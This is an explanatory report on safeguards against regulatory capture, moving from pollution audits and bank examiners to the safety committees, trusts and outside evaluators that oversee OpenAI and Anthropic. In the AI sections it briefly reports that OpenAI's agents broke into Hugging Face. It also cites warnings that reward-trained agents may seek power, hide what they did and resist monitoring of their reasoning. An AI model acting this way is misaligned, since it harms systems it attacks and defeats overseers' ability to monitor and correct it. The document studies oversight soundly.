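A guardian approves a product if B − w·p·H + t is above zero, and most safeguards against capture target one term in this rule. Some limit t, the guardian's private gain from approving. Others keep p, the estimated chance of harm, from depending on the company, or keep the caution weight w from falling. Researchers have measured the effects of only a few of these safeguards, and the best evidence is about who hires and pays the people who check.

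### Who chooses and pays the checker

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly environmental audits of factories that could cause heavy pollution. Each factory hires and pays its own auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollution and reports to the state's pollution control board. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, its teams had to requalify every two years, and the board could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile plant. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

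Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half for a two-year reform with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
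- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the others earned 40,000 or 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants still under the old system, where the auditors did not expect it. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

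| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Audits that put airborne particles just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat measurements in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that audits falsely put within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

The reform therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance, though the first two rows show that some auditors still skewed their figures. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported readings within the limit 18 percentage points less often at reformed plants than at the others. The improvement therefore did not come merely from bringing in more honest firms.

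A separate survey about six months after the last audit visits found that the reformed plants polluted less than those in the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Part of this difference came from a few extremely dirty comparison plants, and it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. The clear improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

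The board's penalties probably explain why. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in more than 70% where pollution was over ten times the limit. Honest reports gave a plant little reason to clean up unless the board was likely to act on them. A safety guardian with an accurate estimate of p but a low w would have the same problem.

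The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, which suggests that accuracy pay had an effect of its own. But this was a comparison over time, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the rise. The parts also support each other. Central payment would do little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor. Random assignment, in turn, needs a fee high enough to cover the cost of taking measurements.

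Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits of less pollution at about $7,300. Two years may be too short to see auditors and re-checkers begin to collude. The re-checkers had some protection against this because their colleges were not allowed to audit plants of this kind and so did not depend on the plants for business.

The reform may be harder to copy where the checker gives an opinion. A college can measure the same chimney again, but two competent engineers can disagree about whether a new aircraft system is safe. Paying each engineer for agreeing with the other would reward conventional opinions and discourage the one who had noticed something new. Random assignment also has a drawback when a product takes months to understand. For complex work such as financial auditing, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors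 for longer than a year.

### Whether higher pay makes officials harder to buy

Higher pay can make a corrupt official's job more costly to lose, but only if someone might catch her. Suppose that a false report has a chance q of exposure, and that exposure would cost the auditor L in future earnings. A company that wants to buy the report must then offer at least

q × L

If an auditor has a 20% chance of being caught (q) and would lose 100,000 rupees if caught (L), bribing the auditor costs 20,000 rupees. Doubling L doubles that price. If nobody re-checks the auditor's work, q is zero, so the price is zero however well the auditor is paid.

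Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky found that higher wages reduced corruption in hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. Duflo and colleagues describe the evidence on raising pay without monitoring as mixed.

Pay also affects who applies. In an experiment in Mexico, Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi varied the salary that the government advertised for public jobs. The higher salary attracted more able applicants without deterring those motivated by public service, and people who were offered the job were more likely to accept it. Higher pay could therefore help a guardian that depends on industry experts because it cannot recruit its own. But it would be expensive, since private employers already pay far more than the patent office does, and the gap is larger in industries that compete hard for specialists.

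### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period is meant to make an official's future job with a regulated firm less valuable. For a year after leaving, senior US federal officials may not contact their former agency to influence its decisions. The Cato Institute notes that such a wait can make a former official's connections less useful. But the federal rule still lets the official join a regulated firm the next day and advise it behind the scenes. It also does little to prevent favours before the official leaves, since the new employer already has its approvals when the restriction begins.

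The rule applies only to officials whose basic pay reaches 86.5% of a set level on the government's executive pay scale. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, used this cutoff to measure how much officials value outside jobs. In payroll records covering 22 million federal employees, they found 35 agencies where unusually many people earned just under the cutoff. They estimate that 31% of staff in these agencies held down their pay to avoid the restrictions, mainly by turning down promotions and taking smaller raises, and gave up about $11,000 on average.

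Evidence from the Securities and Exchange Commission supports this reading. The agency was exempt from the rule until 2013, and its staff began to cluster below the cutoff only after the exemption ended. The employees who clustered there had earlier won more promotions and larger bonuses than their colleagues, so the rule failed to cover some of the people industry was most likely to want.

It is less clear whether the restrictions prevent leniency. Agencies with clustering imposed 51% fewer paperwork requirements than other agencies, and Kalmenovitz and colleagues think this fits capture better than it fits officials using strictness to impress employers. But the agencies differ in many other ways, and fewer forms may be good for the public. Paperwork requirements are also a poor measure of whether officials approved something dangerous.

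The researchers modeled how people choose whether to join the government and how lenient to be once there. The model predicts that abolishing the restrictions would increase leniency by 1.3% and recruitment by 0.1%. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* gives figures from another draft of the study, which put the increase in leniency at almost 3%. Both drafts predict a tiny effect on recruitment, which weakens the warning in ProMarket's *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023) that limits on later jobs could deter talented people. But these predictions are for a one-year ban on contact, and a ban of several years on working in the industry at all could deter far more people.

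Kalmenovitz and colleagues report that earlier studies found cooling-off laws had little effect on public utility commissioners but a significant effect on congressional staff. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* recommends varying the limits according to the agency an official leaves and the role she takes next. A pay threshold does not depend on either. A rule based on duties, such as having assessed a particular firm's product within the past two years, would be harder to avoid by refusing a raise.

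### Moving staff before they grow close

Rotation regularly reassigns officials to oversee different firms. It can protect t because a firm's promise of future favours is worth less to an official who may soon move on, as in the earlier calculation of repeated dealings. It may also protect w by giving officials less time to befriend the people they oversee.

The economist Klaus Abbink tested staff rotation in a laboratory bribery game, with volunteers playing firms and officials. When partners changed each round, bribes were smaller and officials made fewer harmful decisions than when the same pairs stayed together. The result is encouraging, but the game was simple and new officials had no technical knowledge to acquire. The survey of Dutch financial supervisors also gives a reason to doubt the value of rotation, since it found no sign that identification with the industry changed with years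 in the job.

Gujarat's old system already rotated auditors to some extent through its three-year limit, but false reports were still common. A new auditor wanted business from other factories as much as the last one did, so replacing the auditor did not change the incentive. Rotation probably works better for salaried officials, who do not need firms to hire them. But an engineer who takes a year to understand a plant and moves after two spends half her posting learning the job, and the agency may depend on the company to teach her.

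### What a second examiner reveals

Leniency is hard to detect when only one body makes the decisions. US banking provides an unusual comparison because, under a 1994 law, many state-chartered banks alternate between state and federal examiners every 12 or 18 months. Both apply the same rules and rate the bank's safety and soundness. Neither the bank nor the examiners choose whose turn it is, so differences between state and federal ratings should not arise from one examiner tending to visit when the bank is in trouble.

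*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that federal and state examiners gave the same banks. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the main sample covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010. Federal examiners were almost twice as likely as state examiners to lower a rating, and state examiners partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often. The gap was widest in ratings of bank management, where examiners have the most room for judgement.

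Who examined a bank also affected what it did. After federal examinations, banks reported more bad loans, lower profits and more capital to absorb losses. Some began tidying up their accounts before a federal visit. If anything, this would have made the federal examiners' ratings more favourable, so the true difference in toughness may be larger than the ratings show.

Later events suggest that the gap between state and federal ratings arose because state examiners were too lenient, not because federal examiners were too strict. States with the most lenient examiners relative to federal ones had more bank failures, and the gap at an individual bank helped to predict whether it would get into severe trouble. The comparison between states is weaker evidence than the comparison of ratings, because a state in recession may have both lenient examiners and failing banks. The published version of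 *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) is more cautious, saying that the inconsistency "may" make regulation less effective.

The 2012 version of *Inconsistent Regulators* suggested that capture by industry could explain some of the states' leniency. By 2013 the paper found no support for corruption or the revolving door, and attributed the leniency mainly to concern for the local economy and a shortage of trained staff and money. State examiners were most lenient where unemployment was high. This may have been a sincere attempt to protect jobs, but when a bank failed, a national insurance fund paid its depositors, so much of the cost fell outside the state.

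Alternation revealed the difference between the examiners, but it was a laxer safeguard than the previous system, in which both examined each bank in every cycle. Congress had introduced it to spare banks that double burden. A body that wants to compare examiners without examining every case twice could have one handle most cases and another re-examine a random sample. If both have the same bias, however, their ratings will agree and the comparison won't reveal it.

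### Separating safety from promotion

An agency that promotes an industry has a reason to count the benefits of the industry's products heavily and the harms lightly, even if no company offers the agency's staff anything. Governments often respond to a disaster by moving safety regulation to a separate agency, as the United States did for offshore drilling after Deepwater Horizon and Britain had done two decades earlier.

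On 6 July 1988, gas exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea, and 167 people died. Workers had started a pump without knowing that others had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The Department of Energy, which both encouraged oil production and regulated its safety, had inspected the platform shortly before. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found the department's inspections too superficial to test how the operator managed safety.

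In April 1991, following Lord Cullen's November 1990 report on the Piper Alpha disaster, the government moved responsibility for offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive, which had no role in licensing or promoting oil production. Regulations of 1992 then required each operator to submit a safety case, a written argument that it had found the major hazards and controlled them. A platform could not operate until the regulator had accepted its safety case.

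In the two decades after offshore safety regulation moved out of the ministry that promoted oil, operators reported fewer serious oil and gas leaks. But the new regulator, the safety case and a larger inspectorate arrived within a few years of each other, and the companies had their own reasons to avoid another Piper Alpha, so the record cannot show how much the move contributed. Safety cases also depend on the company's own analysis, and moving the regulator does not change that.

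Between 2002 and 2008, the White House budget office scored nearly every US federal programme from 0 to 100 on how well it achieved its goals. Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail?*, combined these into scores for 144 agencies. The 38 that mixed regulation with other work averaged 48 points, against 57 for the rest. The gap was still about 9.5 points after he adjusted for funding and for lasting differences between government departments.

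This supports separation, but another result complicates the usual reason for it, which is that promotion crowds out safety. If that were so, the mixed agencies should have done worse at regulating than at their other work, but they scored 49 on regulation and 48 on everything else. Eric Biber, a legal scholar quoted in Government Executive's *When Goals Collide* (2008), argues that agencies neglect hard-to-measure goals when they conflict with easily measured ones. Safety should be one of the neglected goals, since prevented accidents can't be counted, but Carrigan's scores show no such imbalance.

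The scores are open to question. Agencies set their own goals in consultation with the budget office, so an agency that protects its reputation by setting an easy safety goal could score well. Agencies with more conservative leanings also scored higher under a Republican president. Mixed agencies may have received harder jobs in the first place.

Confusion about priorities explains part of the gap. Staff at mixed agencies were slightly less likely to say they knew how their work related to the agency's goals. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) later found that agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they had to take conflicting stances towards the same people or firms. An agency that both helps a company expand and inspects it has this problem, but one that inspects the company and also runs a laboratory may not.

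Carrigan nevertheless argues that combining functions is sometimes better, because the tasks may need close coordination. Where an oil company drills affects how it can drill safely, so separate leasing and safety offices must keep exchanging information. A government that separates them has to put resources into that exchange or accept that each office will have less information.

### Dividing the information between regulators

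Splitting a regulator in two can also make corruption less profitable, even if neither new regulator is more honest than the original. Laffont and Martimort (1999) showed in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* that dividing tasks and information among self-interested regulators can reduce their discretion and so help prevent capture.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can work. Suppose a company wants to hide a bad result from one test. Hiding it is worth 30 million if a second test went well, but only 10 million if the second test also found problems. A regulator that runs both tests knows the second result, so it can demand up to 30 million for its silence when that test went well.

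If each test instead goes to a different regulator, the first no longer knows how much the company stands to gain. To be sure the company will accept its offer, it can ask for no more than 10 million. If the company must spend 1.5 for every 1 the regulator receives, as in the earlier example of collusion, the regulator gets at most 6.7 million instead of 20 million. The public can therefore keep it honest with a much smaller reward for disclosure.

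Dividing information among regulators no longer protects against capture if they share what they know before bargaining with the company. It also has a serious drawback in safety work, where the danger often lies in how parts interact, as it did with Boeing's MCAS software. A regulator that knows too little to sell its silence at a high price may also fail to recognise the hazard.

*Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) found a related trade-off in a model of price regulation, where having two regulators reduces the firm's rent but also makes production less efficient. Both results are theoretical, and neither comes from observing a real safety agency that was split.

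One compromise would give two bodies the complete file but different powers. For example, one body could approve the product, while the other could only order more tests. The company would then have to influence both, though each review would take staff and time.

### Giving outsiders the file and a right to act

Even with two regulators, both may hear mostly from the same companies. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed tripartism, which brings a public-interest group into the relationship between regulator and firm. The group receives all the information the regulator has, takes part in the regulator's negotiations with the firm, and has the same right to sue or prosecute as the regulator.

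Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to prevent harmful capture without destroying useful cooperation. A regulator may forgive a minor breach because the firm reports it promptly and fixes more than the law requires. The public gains from this, but the same friendly relationship can lead the regulator to overlook a serious breach. A public interest group that sees the regulator's whole file can accept leniency in the minor case and challenge it in the serious one. If the regulator still refuses to act, the group can go to court, so the firm can't rely on winning over the regulator alone.

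The full proposal has rarely been tried, but trade unions provide some evidence on parts of it. In a 1991 study of US workplace safety, David Weil found that unionised employers were more likely to be inspected, faced closer scrutiny during inspections and paid higher penalties. Unions can request inspections, and their representatives can accompany the inspector. Weil's findings show that an informed third party can make enforcement stricter, but not that the stricter enforcement prevented injuries.

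Laffont and Tirole modelled hearings in which advocacy groups could contest a proposal from a regulator that sided with industry. In their model, whether it was safe to give such a regulator more discretion depended partly on how effective the groups were. Hearings give little protection if nobody has the expertise to use them, and most groups that represent the public have fewer resources than a large union. Companies also have legitimate secrets, and a group with a right to sue can delay a safe product as well as a dangerous one.

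A government can instead place a critic inside the regulator. Brett McDonnell and Daniel Schwarcz, in *Regulatory Contrarians* (2011), studied officials whose job is to criticise an agency, with some independence from it but no power to make its decisions. The US National Taxpayer Advocate, for example, works within the tax agency but sends Congress reports that the agency's leaders are not allowed to edit. Such a critic can question an estimate of p that everyone else has accepted, and can tell outsiders when managers dismiss the question.

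McDonnell and Schwarcz rely on case studies, so nobody knows how many bad decisions contrarians prevent. In experiments on group discussion, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that groups produced more and better solutions when one member sincerely disagreed than when a member was assigned to play devil's advocate. If that applies to regulators, an agency should look for a contrarian who already has doubts, and give her access to documents and protection from dismissal.

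### Published reasons and dissents

Publishing the reasons for a decision costs less than creating a new office. It lets outsiders check the guardian's estimate of p and see whether its standards change between cases. Written dissents also keep a record of warnings that the majority rejected. In 1980 a British government committee recommended leaving offshore safety with the Department of Energy, but two trade unionists on the committee dissented and wanted the Health and Safety Executive to take over. The government followed the majority's recommendation until after the Piper Alpha disaster in 1988.

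A guardian can go against its outside advisers even when their advice is public. In November 2020, advisers to the Food and Drug Administration voted on whether the main trial of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, was primary evidence that it worked. Ten voted no, none voted yes and one was uncertain. The agency approved the drug the following June on a different basis, and three advisers resigned. The public vote helped outsiders see that the approval was unusual, and a congressional investigation later criticised how closely the agency had worked with the manufacturer. The company announced in 2024 that it would stop selling the drug.

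Publishing a body's deliberations can discourage its members from disagreeing. In 1993 the Federal Reserve decided to publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after five years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members became less willing to voice disagreement in the meetings after that decision. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat later found that inexperienced members conformed more, but also found signs that they prepared better. A safety body could promptly publish its final reasons, votes and signed dissents while keeping the earlier discussion private. Members could then raise half-formed doubts in private, and the public would still see any serious disagreement that remained.

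### Who guards the challengers

A company can try to capture a challenger in the same ways it would try to capture a regulator, for example by funding its research or hiring its experts. The regulator may also choose a polite group over one likely to embarrass it.

If each challenger needed its own overseer, the chain of overseers would never end. Ayres and Braithwaite instead proposed making the challenger's position contestable, so that a rival group could replace one that had grown too close to the firm. This works best where several groups have members, money and relevant expertise. It works less well for the future victims of a new product, who have no organisation and do not know that they will be harmed. Even an uncaptured group may have priorities of its own, such as protecting its members' jobs or opposing an industry regardless of the evidence.

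Several weak checks can be effective together if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three challengers has a 30% chance of missing a danger or keeping quiet about it. If their failures are independent, all three fail only 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. If all three rely on the same company data and the same funder, they may fail together in nearly 30% of cases. Giving one challenger its own money and data therefore helps more than adding a fourth that depends on the same source.

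Challengers also need less power than the guardian. If a challenger can demand an explanation or a new test but cannot approve anything, a company gains little by capturing only the challenger. A captured challenger may still reassure the public and lead others to stop looking, so challengers should have to disclose their funding and publish what they examined.

| Safeguard | Route it addresses | Strength of evidence | Main cost |
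|---|---|---|---|
| Independent choice and payment of checkers, with re-checks | Economic and cognitive | Strong for measurable pollution, but only as a package | Fees, and less familiarity with each firm |
| Higher pay | Economic | Moderate alongside monitoring, weak alone | Public spending |
| Cooling-off periods | Economic, through future jobs | Good that officials respond, weak that leniency falls | Officials avoid the rule, and longer bans may deter recruits |
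| Staff rotation | Economic and cultural | Weak, mainly a laboratory game | Lost expertise |
| A second examiner | Any route that affects one examiner more than the other | Strong at revealing differences, moderate on the harm they cause | Duplicated work |
| Separating safety from promotion | Conflicting missions | Moderate correlation, with case histories that are hard to interpret | Poorer coordination |
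| Dividing information between regulators | Economic | Theory only | Nobody may see the whole hazard |
| Tripartism | Economic, cognitive and cultural | Limited, mostly from unions | Delay, and funding for outside experts |
| Regulatory contrarians | Cognitive and cultural | Case studies | Staff time, and managers can ignore them |
| Published reasons and dissents | Cognitive capture and drift | Mixed | More guarded discussion |

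## Safety committees and outside assessors chosen by AI companies

The companies that build the most capable AI models choose most of the people who oversee their safety decisions, much as factories in Gujarat once chose and paid the auditors who gave them flattering reports. The AI companies appoint the directors who can stop a release, and they decide which outside assessors to admit and what to show them. The best-known of these arrangements are at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies promised outsiders more access in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the software company Hugging Face in July.

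### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI's commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on TechCrunch. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee.

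When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Kolter sat only on the nonprofit's board, with the right to observe the commercial board's meetings. The committee's other members at the time, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, sat on both boards. They had to judge whether a model was safe while sharing responsibility for the commercial success of the company selling it. Only D'Angelo had joined the board before Sam Altman became chief executive in 2019. Kolter, Nakasone and Seligman joined later, so they count as co-opted by the measure researchers use.

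A committee with formal power may still lose a dispute with the executive. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which then included D'Angelo, dismissed Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days with a mostly new board. The dispute was not about a particular release, but anyone on the committee who considers blocking one knows that most of the directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats.

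Kolter told AP in November 2025 that the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a model until it met certain conditions. He would not say whether the committee had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. According to Sizov, he had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents as of 11 September 2026. A strict committee that wins its arguments in private would look the same from outside as one that approves everything. If the committee published its votes and brief reasons after each release, outsiders could start to tell which kind it is.

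The committee also depends on the company for most of its information. OpenAI's staff run many of the tests, and an internal Safety Advisory Group oversees the work. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, that group's chair in 2025 had been at OpenAI for five years, and its leaders served one-year terms. Rotation may bring in fresh opinions, but each new leader still works for the executives.

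OpenAI also moved its head of preparedness, who was responsible for catastrophic risks, to other work in July 2024. His successor left the job less than a year later and joined a team working on healthcare. The committee lost an experienced adviser each time, though the moves don't show that the company considered either man too cautious.

### Paul Christiano joins the committee

In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. As a member of OpenAI's technical staff from 2017 to 2021, he helped develop a widely used method of training language models on human feedback. He is also a non-voting observer on the commercial board, according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*.

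In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he feared people might soon lose control of AI permanently. AI systems may become able to do all the work of AI research, which OpenAI has predicted could happen within 18 months, and better systems would then speed up their own improvement. Companies also train their agents to maximize reward, and such agents may learn to seek power and hide what they have done. He put the risk of losing control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, stressing that these were subjective beliefs. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to make the risk acceptable, but he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly.

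Christiano would be an unlikely choice for a company that wanted a docile overseer. But he has only one vote, and a respected critic's presence can reassure the public even if his colleagues always outvote him. He wrote that his joining was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge AI companies by behaviour they can verify.

Christiano's statement may also help outsiders detect drift, which is difficult when nobody recorded a guardian's views at the start. If Christiano puts the three-year risk at 2% in 2028, they can ask what evidence changed his mind.

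He has ties to several of the bodies involved. He used to work for OpenAI and, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* (2023), was an early member of the trust that oversees Anthropic. He also founded the Alignment Research Center. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, began there before becoming independent, and it now assesses OpenAI. These ties may help him recognise good work, but they also make it harder for him to criticise people he knows.

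Christiano is also a technology adviser to the US government, according to Raj. He could therefore advise the government about a company whose releases he helps to approve. The usual remedy is recusal, or stepping aside from decisions that involve a conflict of interest. In his statement, Christiano did not mention the government role or name any decisions he would leave to others. A useful list of recusals would cover both his advice to the government on OpenAI and its rivals and committee decisions that depend on the government's findings.

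### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gives an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to choose directors. The company is a public benefit corporation, whose board may weigh a public mission alongside investors' profits. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how a special class of shares, Class T, lets the Trust elect a gradually increasing number of directors. Anthropic says the Trust is meant to have five trustees, with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. It also says that existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic" and that no trustee has a financial stake in the company.

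In late 2023 the Trust had elected one of the five directors. According to Anthropic, the Trust's appointees became a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined. The board now has seven members.

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, valuing it at $1.5 trillion, according to WFTV's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*. The Trust kept its power to elect and remove a majority of the board. It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the company's filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust.

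The ban on trustees holding a financial stake removes the most obvious way they could profit from a launch, but it does not apply to the people who supply them with information. Each founder holds more than 240 million shares, counting certain options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Each founder's holding is worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Employees can now sell their vested shares, so a test result that delays a model could reduce the wealth of the people who ran the test.

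The Trust's power over appointments also makes Anthropic less likely to end up with a board chosen under its chief executive's influence, but the company has a say in who becomes a trustee. Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that because the Trust controls most of the board, Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" and do not require it to have an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used that exemption to give a seat on the committee to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

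The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has relevant experience because he runs a company that has to satisfy strict drug regulators. But neither man is an AI researcher, so they must rely on others to judge how dangerous a model is. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The Trust's main power is also slow to use. A trustee who thinks next week's release is dangerous can only try to persuade the directors or help to replace them.

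Other large developers have relied more on their own executives. Google DeepMind reviews safety through internal councils of its leaders and researchers. In 2019 Google announced an outside council on AI ethics and dissolved it about a week later, after staff objected to one of its members. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company's decisions on individual posts on its social networks, but it does not approve AI models. Meta funds the board through a separate trust, which makes it harder for the company to punish an unwelcome ruling by cutting the board's budget.

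### Three dismissals and a letter to the committee

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which investigated the attack with another nonprofit, Redwood Research.

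Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but did not tell him what he had done wrong. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that he believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing company secrets.

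Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, put their case to the Safety and Security Committee and two other OpenAI bodies. They wrote that Wang had received access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the company had not done so. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. They asked OpenAI to:

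- keep its promise to give outside assessors ongoing, employee-like access;
- stop developments that make models harder to monitor, for example by making it harder to follow a model's written reasoning;
- state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. On 9 October, its research leaders added that an internal investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter described. They said that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns and that it was completing contracts with outside assessors. Their full statement, published in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after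 ‘significant breach of trust’*, gives no details of the breach because OpenAI usually keeps such matters private.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI has not released its investigation, and the researchers may not know everything it found. The charge of retaliation would be stronger if there were evidence that OpenAI had kept other employees who shared similar information but had raised no safety concerns. The committee can look for such cases more easily than outsiders can.

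The dismissals could weaken oversight even if OpenAI had good reason for them. Committee members and assessors depend on employees to tell them about problems, and employees who are unsure what they may say will probably say less. The three researchers wrote that former colleagues were already afraid to speak. Nobody has published data on this effect, but the committee could check whether employees reported fewer concerns after October.

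The letter also shows that people already move between assessors and the companies they assess. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, another of OpenAI's assessors, and Wang had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute. Their dispute with OpenAI shows that people who take industry jobs do not always adopt the industry's view.

### What the companies promised outside assessors

OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. These groups often had little time. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI agreed to give the nonprofit SecureBio five business days to test it for dangerous biological capabilities. SecureBio got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A voluntary standard that several assessors have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

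An embedded assessor works inside the company, with access to some of its internal systems and staff. METR and Redwood Research tried a short version of this arrangement when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. OpenAI provided a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

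In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators to Anthropic and said they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would also admit assessors and give them employee-like access.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. One of its four measures commits the companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The one-page accord is voluntary and has no rules on who chooses the auditor or what the auditor may see. A company could apparently meet this commitment by hiring a friendly auditor to answer one narrow question.

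Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. NPR reports that Faculty's staff will have access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Accenture also has a separate partnership with Anthropic to encourage companies to adopt Anthropic's products. A harsh report from Faculty could damage that partnership, and the companies' press releases did not address the potential conflict. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators need independence and transparency if people are to trust them. Accenture could make Faculty's independence more credible by publishing rules that keep Accenture's sales staff away from Faculty's reports.

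### The argument over who controls the reports

On 5 October, less than a month after the pledges, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides got to know each other. If that applies to Faculty, its first embedded evaluator, Anthropic can withhold approval of Faculty's reports. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports. It said it removed confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made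 major redactions.

The companies worry that an assessor could carry trade secrets to a competitor. One proposal was to have their employees watch the assessors at work. Another was to bar an assessor embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both would protect secrets, but the second would make an assessor more dependent on the goodwill of the one company she studies. It would also prevent her from comparing that company's practices directly with a rival's, which is one of the better ways to notice that a standard has slipped.

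More than 200 researchers signed a public letter with their own minimum conditions. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented them as part of its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz quotes many of the terms on thezvi, and they vary widely.

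| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by earning rewards | METR sets priorities within an agreed scope; the scope of a second study is still under discussion |
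| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; it cannot publish results about internal-only models; a broader study may follow in early 2027 |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

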